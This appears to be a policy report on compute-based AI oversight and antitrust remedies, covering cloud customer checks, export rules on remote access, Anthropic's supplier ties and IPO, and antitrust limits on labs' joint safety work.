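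Reporting thresholds rely on these properties. In 2023 a US executive order told developers to report training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it averages 34 per cent of that speed, finishing such a run in 90 days takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{990\times10^{12}\times0.34\times90\times86{,}400}\approx38{,}000\text{ chips}$$

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give a higher figure, about 60,000. At either figure, the chips alone would need as much electricity as a large industrial site.

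Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to act as intermediaries between AI labs and the government, much as banks do in fighting money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft, record how many chips each customer used, check those customers, and cut off any that broke the rules.

Such a customer check is often called "know your customer", a term from banking. When a customer asks for enough chips to train a frontier model, the cloud company confirms the customer's identity and owners and asks what the chips are for. It then compares the answer with how the chips are used. Billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, while power use and network traffic help distinguish training a model from running one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95 per cent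 accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who try to disguise their work.

These checks show how much computing a lab does but very little about how careful the lab is. A cloud company cannot tell whether a lab tested a model for dangerous abilities without seeing the lab's code and data.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that cloud companies could legally or profitably monitor customers on the scale required. That objection applies more to monitoring millions of AI users than to checking the few companies that rent tens of thousands of chips. A more serious limitation is that some dangerous models need little compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls oversight through intermediaries such as cloud companies necessary but insufficient, partly because people can run freely downloadable models outside the big clouds.

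### What governments have built and dropped

Governments have announced much more of this system than they have built. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to check them.

| Measure | Main duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Labs report very large training runs, and owners report very large clusters | A new order ended it in January 2025 |
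| US customer-identification rule, January 2024 | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Still only a proposal in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Developers assess risks and report serious incidents for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporters need licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights | BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
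| US policy on chip exports to China, January 2026 | Exporters of certain chips need customer checks and safeguards on remote access | In effect since 15 January 2026 |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centres need licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute | In force |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports. The proposed customer-identification rule would also have let the department cut off some foreign customers, according to National Law Review. The January 2026 policy allows case-by-case export approval for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Most of the surviving federal measures concern foreign customers, so American labs have fewer federal reporting duties than in 2024. A California law in force since January 2026 adds some state duties, including reporting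 critical safety incidents.

Some researchers want chips to have built-in meters that count their operations. A regulator could then deal mainly with a few chip designers, and the number of data-centre owners would matter much less. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters and that it would take another four years to get them into enough chips. A competition remedy ordered today would probably take effect before then.

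### Counting suppliers, owners and renters

A remedy can change the number of chip suppliers, data-centre owners or labs that rent from them, and each number affects oversight differently.

Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. A regulator could use these suppliers' records to learn how many chips exist and who first received them. But the first buyer is sometimes a server assembler, so sales records alone do not show where every chip ends up.

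Data-centre owners are harder to count. At the end of 2025, the five largest had 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, Chinese companies just over 5 per cent and SpaceX roughly 3 per cent. The remaining fifth, about 4.2 million H100-equivalents, belonged to owners that Epoch AI cannot fully identify. If each had exactly 38,000, there would be about 110 owners. Some own far more and many own far less, so the number that could host a reportable training run is lower, perhaps a few dozen. Companies may also own a data centre jointly, in which case a reporting rule has to specify which of them is responsible.

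Of the five labs with the most compute, only OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab mostly use their parent companies' chips, and SpaceX owns most of what it uses.

| Group | Estimate | What a regulator can learn from it | Remedy most likely to change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | Five main ones | How many chips exist and who bought them | Opening CUDA |
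| Data-centre owners | Five with 71% of compute, perhaps a few dozen able to host a reportable run | Which customers use how many chips | Selling the cloud businesses |
| Frontier labs that rent | Two of the five largest | What the chips are for | Spinning off a lab |

Limits on exclusive deals might complicate oversight even if all three numbers stay the same. While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, its records covered almost everything OpenAI did. OpenAI now has several other suppliers, and each sees only part of OpenAI's work.

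A lab could exploit this to avoid scrutiny by dividing its work among providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that splitting work this way would be hard to detect unless cloud companies shared information, and that work on customer checks was progressing too slowly. Heim and colleagues were less worried in 2024, because few companies could supply enough compute. A remedy that created many large clouds would weaken that protection.

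Rival cloud companies risk breaking competition law if they share information about their customers with each other. It would be safer for each company to report to a government agency, which could add up a lab's total compute use without showing any company another's figures.

### The chance of covering every owner

A simple calculation shows why the number of owners matters. Suppose a regulator effectively covers an owner if it has accurate records of who uses the owner's chips and can have a customer cut off. If it covers each of $n$ owners with an independent probability of 0.95, the chance that it covers all of them is

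$$0.95^n$$

If each owner independently has a 5 per cent chance of a gap in oversight, the probability of having no gaps is 0.86 for three owners, 0.60 for ten and 0.21 for thirty. To cover thirty owners as reliably as three, the regulator would have to reduce the chance of a gap at each owner to about 0.5 per cent.

The 0.95 is made up, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Owners buy similar software, hire the same law firms and interpret the same regulations, so a trick or mistake that defeats one owner's checks may defeat many. Suppose instead that a common reporting standard has a 4 per cent chance of a fault that leaves every owner uncovered. If the standard works, each owner still has a 1 per cent chance of a gap of its own. The chance of covering any particular owner is almost unchanged, at $0.96\times0.99\approx0.95$, but the chance of covering all of them is now much higher.

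| Owners | All covered, independent gaps | All covered, mostly shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The common standard makes the regulator more likely to lose sight of all three owners at once. This would happen in about one case in 25, compared with one in 8,000 if the owners' gaps were independent. A regulator that adopts a common standard should therefore keep a separate source of evidence, such as records of electricity use or chip sales, that does not fail at the same time.

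Competition could also make gaps more likely at many owners at once. Chile's car-testing stations became more lenient when they gained a competitor, and cloud companies might do the same if customers preferred lighter checks. If competition lowered the probability of covering each of ten owners to 0.90, the chance of covering them all would fall from 0.60 to 0.35.

The size of each gap also matters. If all owners are the same size, the regulator can expect to miss 5 per cent of compute however many there are. But one gap would hide a third of the world's compute if there were three owners, and a thirtieth if there were thirty. On figures for the end of 2025, a thirtieth is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceX's AI division was using, so each of the thirty owners would still be large enough to worry about.

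Selling the three big cloud businesses might create as many as three more large owners. If the regulator had to cover only the five largest owners, adding three would reduce its chance of covering them all from 0.77 to 0.66. If it already had to cover thirty, adding three would reduce that chance only from 0.21 to 0.18. The existing smaller owners are a bigger problem for oversight than the new owners a break-up would create.

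### Whether independent clouds would report more honestly

So far the calculation treats all owners as equally willing to cooperate. Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud company with close ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, because both gain from the lab's rapid progress. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders scrutinise such companies more closely. They also say antitrust limits on the closest partnerships could improve oversight.

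Epoch AI's central estimates imply that the five labs with the most computing power used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceX used 3.2 million of these, or 52 per cent, and mostly had no outside supplier to check their reports. If Google spun off DeepMind and rented it the same chips, Google would become its outside supplier, and the share without one would fall to about 26 per cent. If Google instead sold its cloud business but kept DeepMind's data centres, the share would stay at 52 per cent.

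Google would be a more credible check on DeepMind if it kept no shares in it and did not start another lab. Even then, it would want to keep DeepMind as a paying customer. A small cloud company may depend even more on a single lab, since losing that customer could ruin it. It is likely to report most honestly during a chip shortage, when it can easily find another customer.

Concentration can also weaken the regulator. Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies may try to use government control over compute for their own ends, which is known as regulatory capture. If three companies understand the technology far better than the regulator does, the regulator may adopt rules that suit them. Its threats are also less believable, because a government could suspend a small cloud company's licence but could hardly close Amazon's data centres when hospitals, banks and its own departments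 rely on them. This argument comes from general political experience, since no government has yet tried to enforce a full system of compute-based oversight against a hyperscaler.

More owners would make oversight more expensive, but probably not prohibitively so. If inspecting one owner cost $5 million a year, inspecting thirty would cost $150 million. Epoch AI puts the industry's annual capital spending at nearly $1 trillion, so the inspections would cost about 0.015 per cent of that. Finding enough qualified inspectors may be harder than paying for them. The owners' compliance costs fall most heavily on the smallest companies, and Heim and colleagues worry that this could strengthen the hyperscalers.

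For oversight, the argument for spinning off a lab is stronger than the argument against adding a few cloud owners. But the argument for a spin-off depends on outside suppliers reporting more honestly than parent companies do, and nobody has measured that for AI.

### The American rule on remote access

The US rule of November 2026 is the most important current example of a government requiring data centres to check their customers. Export controls already restricted the sale of advanced American chips to Chinese companies. But BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing power remotely, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy.

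Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts supplying such a company later. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The licence requirement does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

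The threshold is far below the frontier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For H100s, that is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990\times16}\approx760\text{ chips}$$

At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than 12 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The rule therefore covers many owners that could never host a frontier training run. It also counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot count each building separately.

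The rule shows that a government can impose customer checks on many owners at once, but its purpose is national security, and it is a poor substitute for AI safety oversight. It requires a data centre to find out who owns a customer but doesn't require it to check whether the customer's model is dangerous, so an American lab that did no safety testing would pass.

BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to handle the licences. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past data-centre deals contestable.

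One provision favours companies that are already large. The rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for companies with American headquarters if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Amazon could therefore expand in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor. American officials may trust Amazon more, and a few familiar companies are easier to supervise, but the exemption works against the competition remedies by making it harder for new owners to enter the market.

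Data centres that already supplied large amounts of compute to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If BIS published how many applied and how many it found by other means, those counts would provide the first real figure to replace the made-up 0.95.

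## Judging what a remedy would do to safety-focused labs

Remedies aimed at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would also affect the AI labs that rely on those companies for money and chips. Some of these labs say that reducing the dangers of AI is one of their main purposes. The largest of these, Anthropic, had to describe its suppliers in detail before its initial public offering in November 2026.

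### Anthropic's ties to its suppliers

The spending figures in the table come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. A dash means no significant direct tie.

| Supplier | Equity | Minimum compute spending | Chips | Sales of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converts all its loan notes | $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Trainium | Through AWS |
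| Google | 13.7% | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | TPUs | Through Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | Promised up to $5 billion in 2025 | $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Nvidia GPUs in Azure | Through Azure |
| Nvidia | Agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the IPO | – | GPUs, through Azure and SpaceX | – |

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. Both companies have also promised more money on conditions set out in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Google will provide up to $20 billion by the end of 2030 if Anthropic's revenue meets certain targets, though Google's share purchase alongside the IPO could halve that sum. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The agreements limit Amazon to 12 per cent of Anthropic and Google to 14.99 per cent, but each investor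 can waive its own limit, and Amazon appears to have done so.

Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end the three contracts early only if the supplier commits a serious breach, though it can also cancel any capacity Microsoft fails to deliver. The minimums average about $34 billion a year over the contracts. Together, they make up less than a third of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes as mostly for computing.

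SpaceX, which trains rival models, may soon supply Anthropic with more than the three cloud minimums combined. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the promised capacity arrives in December 2026. From early 2027, either company can end their agreements with 90 days' notice. A remedy that covered only the hyperscalers would leave Anthropic exposed to a competitor that could take back its chips within three months.

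Anthropic is less dependent on any one kind of chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also uses AMD chips and spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips. Few smaller labs could afford to do the same.

Cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays Reuters' reporting that sales through Amazon and Google provided 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic paid them about 16 cents of each dollar. A cloud company could therefore hurt Anthropic by promoting its own models more heavily, even without limiting Anthropic's access to chips.

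Anthropic names several of these risks itself. Forlini quotes the company's warning that the hyperscalers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn enough about its business to inform their own strategies. According to a confidential draft, cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and terms, which might affect how they allocate computing power. Competition authorities worry about much the same harms. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are not evidence that any supplier has behaved this way.

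### The attempt to make Google sell its stake

In November 2024, as part of the Google search case, the US Justice Department and a group of states proposed that Google sell its investments in AI companies. VOA's *US drops antitrust case against Google over AI, not Chrome* names Anthropic among the companies affected. The enforcers worried that AI products that answer questions could become rivals to Google's search engine, and that Google might use its money to gain influence over them.

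Anthropic objected in a February 2025 court filing, arguing that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to compete in "the tight race at the AI frontier" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2025). Anthropic added that the sale would strengthen its much larger rivals, and so cause the kind of harm to competition that the enforcers wanted to repair.

The enforcers withdrew the proposal on 7 March 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says that evidence gathered for the remedies hearing showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The enforcers still worried about Google's influence, so they asked instead that Google be required to report a new stake in an AI company, even one in the form of a loan, at least 30 days before the deal. If the enforcers asked for more information,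 Google would have had to wait another 30 days after supplying it.

Judge Mehta refused to impose even that duty, so the trial court's ruling put no special limit on Google's AI investments. In March 2026, Google bought another $10 billion of Anthropic's shares.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping a rich investor, but part of its objection was sound. Although a sale of Google's shares to someone else would take no money out of Anthropic, it could make it harder for Anthropic to raise more, because both companies would be looking for buyers at the same time. Suppose a lab worth $60 billion wants to raise $5 billion while an investor has to sell 14 per cent of it within a few months. The investor's shares are worth $8.4 billion, so buyers have to put up $13.4 billion instead of $5 billion.

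If the sale lowered the share price by 10 per cent, the lab would have to give its new investors 8.5 per cent of the company instead of 7.7 per cent, which would be tolerable. A failed attempt to raise money would be much worse, because the lab might then be unable to pay for its next model. The objection was therefore strong against a quick sale but weak against one spread over several years.

The claim about larger rivals is less convincing because Google was one of them. Letting Google keep its stake gave it a share of a competitor's profits, which is also a competition problem. The withdrawal doesn't settle whether Google should have to sell, because the Justice Department cited only a risk and no court ruled on the question.

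A sale would be far larger today. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the IPO valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and raised $81 billion, the most of any IPO on record. At that price, Google's 13.7 per cent stake would be worth about $205 billion, or two and a half times what the IPO raised. But the shares now trade on a stock exchange, so Google could sell them gradually. It could also distribute them to its own shareholders, which would require no buyers.

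An order covering Amazon would also have to deal with the Anthropic loan notes it holds. Technopolis News reports that these convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, while the IPO price was $83. If a court made Amazon accept cash repayment instead, Anthropic's other shareholders would gain a great deal at Amazon's expense. Letting Amazon convert the notes and then sell the shares would avoid this.

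### Which ties each remedy would cut

| Remedy | Equity | Compute contracts | Chips | Sales through clouds | What could replace the lost tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on cloud companies owning stakes in labs | Cut | Kept | Kept | Kept | Public markets |
| Ramzanali's separation bill | Cut, unless the stake is truly passive | In doubt | Kept, if the contracts survive | In doubt | Public markets, the lab's own data centres, direct sales |
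| Limits on exclusive deals | Kept | Loosened at most | Kept | Perhaps freer terms | Several suppliers |
| Cloud switching rules | Kept | Kept | Kept | Slightly loosened | Direct sales |
| Ban on tied chip sales | Kept | Kept | Loosened | Kept | Several suppliers |
| Ban on chip suppliers owning stakes in labs | Nvidia's cut | Kept | Kept | Kept | Public markets |

Limits on exclusive deals would hardly affect Anthropic, because it already buys from several competing suppliers. Its minimum spending with Google averages about $16.5 billion a year. That is 42 per cent of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate, well below the 80 per cent threshold in EU competition rules.

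Public markets could replace the suppliers' money, at least for a lab as large as Anthropic. Its IPO raised more than twice the $35 billion that Google and Amazon had conditionally promised in total. But Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the previous quarter. A lab with promising research and few customers could not count on the same demand from investors, and even Anthropic might have struggled in a falling market.

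Anthropic is also trying to rely less on its competitors' data centres. Forlini reports that under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and electricity and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The chip designer Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion. Anthropic would control this compute as a long-term renter, and its main financier would not sell a rival to Claude. However, Broadcom also helps Google design its TPUs, so Anthropic would still not be fully independent of Google's suppliers.

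Publicly funded compute is far too small to fill the gap. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful public machines for AI research when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, more than 200 times as many.

Ramzanali's bill is meant to protect labs from their suppliers, but it could make Anthropic's position worse. Because the bill exempts private clouds, SpaceX could comply by ending its rentals and keeping the chips for its own models. Anthropic might then lose its biggest supplier. A transition rule requiring cloud companies to honour existing leases would reduce this danger, but only if it also stopped them from using ordinary cancellation clauses.

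### Patient money and pressure for revenue

Rich investors can allow a lab to be more careful. In 2025, according to 龙, Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. It could sustain that loss only because investors were willing to wait for profits. A lab that had to cover its costs from sales would have been under much more pressure to release models as soon as they worked.

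The money it has raised since then gives Anthropic some room to pause. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. The IPO added roughly $79 billion after the part that went to shareholders selling their own stock, and the sale of non-voting shares to its suppliers should add another $26 billion. That makes about $237 billion. EconoTimes puts its obligations at $70.7 billion for the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about $117 billion a year after the first. Ignoring salaries and other costs, Anthropic could therefore pay for its compute for over two years with no revenue at all:

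$$1+\frac{237-70.7}{117}\approx2.4\text{ years}$$

The calculation shows that delaying one model by a few months would not bankrupt Anthropic, although no company would willingly use up its savings like this. Anthropic therefore could not truthfully cite a lack of money as a reason to skip safety tests.

The funding terms, by contrast, favour growth. Google's further financing depends on revenue targets, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but a lab that held back a profitable model could lose funding when it most needed it. Amazon's milestones reward Anthropic for adding capacity. Neither condition refers to safety, and an investor can enforce them without voting rights.

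Fixed compute bills add to the pressure on Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time. The company's results can also change quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the $567 million loss followed an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

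Replacing Google and Amazon with public shareholders might increase or reduce the pressure on Anthropic. Public shareholders can't withhold computing capacity or copy what they learn about the business. But they see results every three months, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep staff who are partly paid in shares. An order to sell the stakes would be safer for Anthropic while it has plenty of cash than during a downturn.

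### Whether Anthropic's voting structure protects it

Investors have very little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three arrangements that limit it:

- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the "responsible development" of AI against shareholders' profits.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board.
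- A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

If Amazon, Google and Nvidia sold their non-voting shares in Anthropic to outsiders, those shares would generally become ordinary voting shares. The founders' share would still carry 50.1 per cent of the votes, so outside shareholders could not outvote it even if they united. A forced sale would therefore not give control of Anthropic to investors who wanted it to move faster, though it could change who controls a lab with ordinary shares.

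The structure does much less to protect safety from the founders. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and he thinks it serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. He expects it to become more powerful once enough founders have left. The founders and employees also own shares, so they have a reason to want growth. The trust also can't make Google lend money or SpaceX renew a contract.

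OpenAI's experience with Microsoft suggests that an investor's access to technology may matter more than its votes. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged it in 2024. Because it already had the model, Microsoft could run the test without waiting for a safety decision or persuading OpenAI to change one.

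Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 is the better-known episode but weaker evidence. The board had dismissed him for a lack of candour, not for a particular safety decision, and according to the CMA, Microsoft did not drive his return. Neither case involved Anthropic, but they suggest that a regulator worried about how investors affect safety should examine the contract clauses on access to models before the size of the investors' shareholdings.

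### Smaller companies and researchers

Remedies that Anthropic could survive might do much more harm to smaller organisations. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 both Alphabet and Nvidia had invested in it, and Google was supplying it with TPUs. A company with no product cannot easily sell shares to the public. If the law barred Safe Superintelligence's suppliers from investing, the company would depend on venture capital funds, which provided most of its first $1 billion but usually want a return within about ten years.

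Non-profit researchers often need free compute more than investment. EleutherAI, a group that studies how language models work, trained a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022 on 96 Nvidia chips that CoreWeave provided. It had trained an earlier model on TPUs from a Google programme for researchers. Ramzanali's ban on free cloud credits, if read strictly, could end such gifts.

An exemption for non-profit research would weaken the remedy very little. It could require that any computing power a cloud company donates come without exclusivity or any right to the results. Researchers who study the donor's models would still be in an awkward position, because they might need to criticise the donor. Public compute is a better replacement for these researchers than for Anthropic, since a few hundred chips are enough for a great deal of safety research.

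### Whether a safety-focused competitor slows the race

How much this matters depends on whether a lab like Anthropic makes AI development safer. Its supporters argue that a careful lab has to be at the frontier to study the most dangerous models and influence the industry. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic may deserve some of the credit, but the British government was also pressing labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

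Critics reply that Anthropic is one more competitor and is moving fast. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In its 2025 objection, Anthropic defended Google's stake partly by arguing that it needed to stay competitive.

Gan's race model offers a rough comparison. In his main scenario, adding a third lab that races raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent, while adding one that holds back raises it only to 57 per cent. The model leaves out safety research that other labs can copy and any influence the careful lab has on the law, which supporters would say are the main reasons for having such a lab. It also assumes that without the third lab, its researchers would not work for the other two.

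A ban on suppliers owning minority stakes would shift frontier AI development towards labs owned by very large companies, because it would reduce Anthropic's funding while leaving Google DeepMind with Google's advertising profits and Meta's lab with Meta's. Someone who thinks Anthropic mostly adds to the race might welcome its decline, but would also have to want those labs to become stronger. A separation that applied to both wholly owned labs and minority stakes would avoid that bias, but would be much harder to carry out.

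## Adding safety conditions to a competition remedy

Safety conditions can reduce some of the risks of a competition remedy, but the legal power behind the remedy limits which conditions it can include. A court order has to address the violation in the case, so a judge who had found unlawful exclusive contracts might refuse to add a rule on model testing, much as Judge Mehta refused remedies that did not fit the Google search case. Congress would have much more freedom. A competition authority could also defend some safety conditions on competition grounds, because a buyer that cannot keep its engineers or protect its models will not compete effectively.

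### Conditions to write into the order

**Testing the buyer.** Authorities usually have to approve whoever buys a business in a forced sale, but they mainly check whether the buyer has the money and skill to compete. They sometimes misjudge this. In 2015 the FTC let the American supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merge if they sold 168 stores. Haggen, a chain of 18 stores, bought 146 of them and filed for bankruptcy within the year.

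Nuclear power offers a better precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates safety, must approve a new owner's technical and financial qualifications before the owner can take over an American reactor's licence. This requirement may help explain why utilities' sales of reactors to other companies did no visible harm. When an AI lab is sold, the authority could similarly check whether the buyer can protect model weights from theft, test models for dangerous abilities, and keep paying for both in a bad year. A spin-off has no buyer, but the authority could examine the new company's plans and budget in the same way.

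Most of the companies able to meet a safety condition on buyers would be existing labs and hyperscalers, and a sale to one of them would increase concentration. An authority could instead approve a less experienced buyer if the lab's safety team moved with the business being sold.

Antitrust settlements often require the seller to let key staff join the buyer and to waive any contracts that would stop them. There is also a precedent for making a buyer keep the seller's promises. When the failed online shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list in 2000, the FTC agreed to a sale only if the buyer was in a related business and would honour Toysmart's privacy policy. A remedy could similarly require the buyer of an AI lab's assets to honour the lab's published safety policy, take over its incident records and assume any duty to monitor training runs.

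Model weights need a separate clause because the seller can keep a copy, unlike with a factory. The order should either require the seller to delete its copy or hold both companies to the same safety commitments.

A rule that opens cloud access should let providers turn away dangerous customers, but a provider could use safety as an excuse to refuse a rival. Two earlier remedies avoided this problem by having a public authority do the vetting. When the CMA made Britain's largest banks open customers' account data to other companies, only companies authorised by the financial regulator could use it. In the Google search case, Google does not have to share search data with a competitor until the government decides that the competitor meets data-security standards and poses no risk to national security.

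An agency could certify AI labs in a similar way. A lab would then not have to repeat the checks whenever it changed cloud provider, and one that lost its certificate for misuse could not simply move to another cloud.

**Phasing in the change.** AT&T had two years between its 1982 settlement and its break-up. Its former local companies then generally had until September 1986 to finish giving all long-distance companies equal connections.

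A slow timetable is riskier with compute because the total grows quickly. Suppose Halden, the imaginary company from the worked example on separation, spins off its lab and guarantees it 300,000 chips for two years. If the world's AI compute keeps tripling each year, the lab's share will fall to a ninth of its starting level by the end. The guarantee should therefore grow with Halden's own stock of chips, and the lab should be free to rent elsewhere from the first day. The order should also avoid a handover while the lab is testing a new model, when a change of staff could cause someone to miss a warning.

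**Setting review dates.** After the AT&T settlement, the Justice Department agreed to report to the court every three years on whether the restrictions on the local companies were still needed. At recent growth rates, the world's AI compute would multiply by 27 in that time, so yearly reviews would make more sense. Reviews can also lengthen a remedy. A 2002 order against Microsoft was due to end in 2007, but the judge extended parts of it, eventually until 2011, largely because Microsoft had been slow to produce technical documents that other companies needed.

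The first review should come before any step that is hard to reverse. For example, Halden could lease its data centres to a new cloud company for a year and transfer ownership only if the customer checks still worked.

### When safety cooperation becomes an agreement between rivals

Each of these conditions binds one company, but some safety measures need several companies to agree, and a separation can make such agreements legally riskier. American law treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one company, so Google and DeepMind can decide together to delay a model. If they were separate, the same decision would be an agreement between two companies. A court would probably treat that agreement fairly leniently if Google only rented chips to DeepMind, but less so if Google had started a competing lab.

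Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal "per se", meaning a good motive is no defence. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

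The forms of cooperation in the table come from Felstead's list. The legal risks given are approximate because they depend heavily on the details of each agreement.

| Cooperation between labs | Main legal risk |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Each learns what the other is about to release |
| Sharing incidents and safety methods | The exchange spreads to prices, customers or plans |
| Setting safety standards | Newcomers cannot afford to meet them |
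| Pausing when a model proves dangerous | A court sees an agreement to restrict output |

A joint pause is the hardest case. Felstead thinks it could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as a restriction on output, which competition law treats with great suspicion. OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. In it, OpenAI promises that if a careful competitor comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing without making an agreement, but assisting the other lab would presumably require one.

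Legal uncertainty may discourage even lawful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though commercial secrecy would explain it equally well. Labs can also work through an intermediary. Felstead describes an information-sharing arrangement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but very little about how the arrangement works is public.

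### Safe harbours and the cartel objection

A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal action. Felstead proposes two that Congress could create by building on existing laws:

- **Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint ventures. It can also limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead would require such a pause to respond to a demonstrated risk, have a time limit and be open to review.
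- **Sharing warnings.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption could cover dangerous behaviour in AI models. It would protect warnings but not a joint slowdown.

Official guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead wants them to issue new guidelines that cover AI safety. A group of labs can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", a statement of how it views a particular plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

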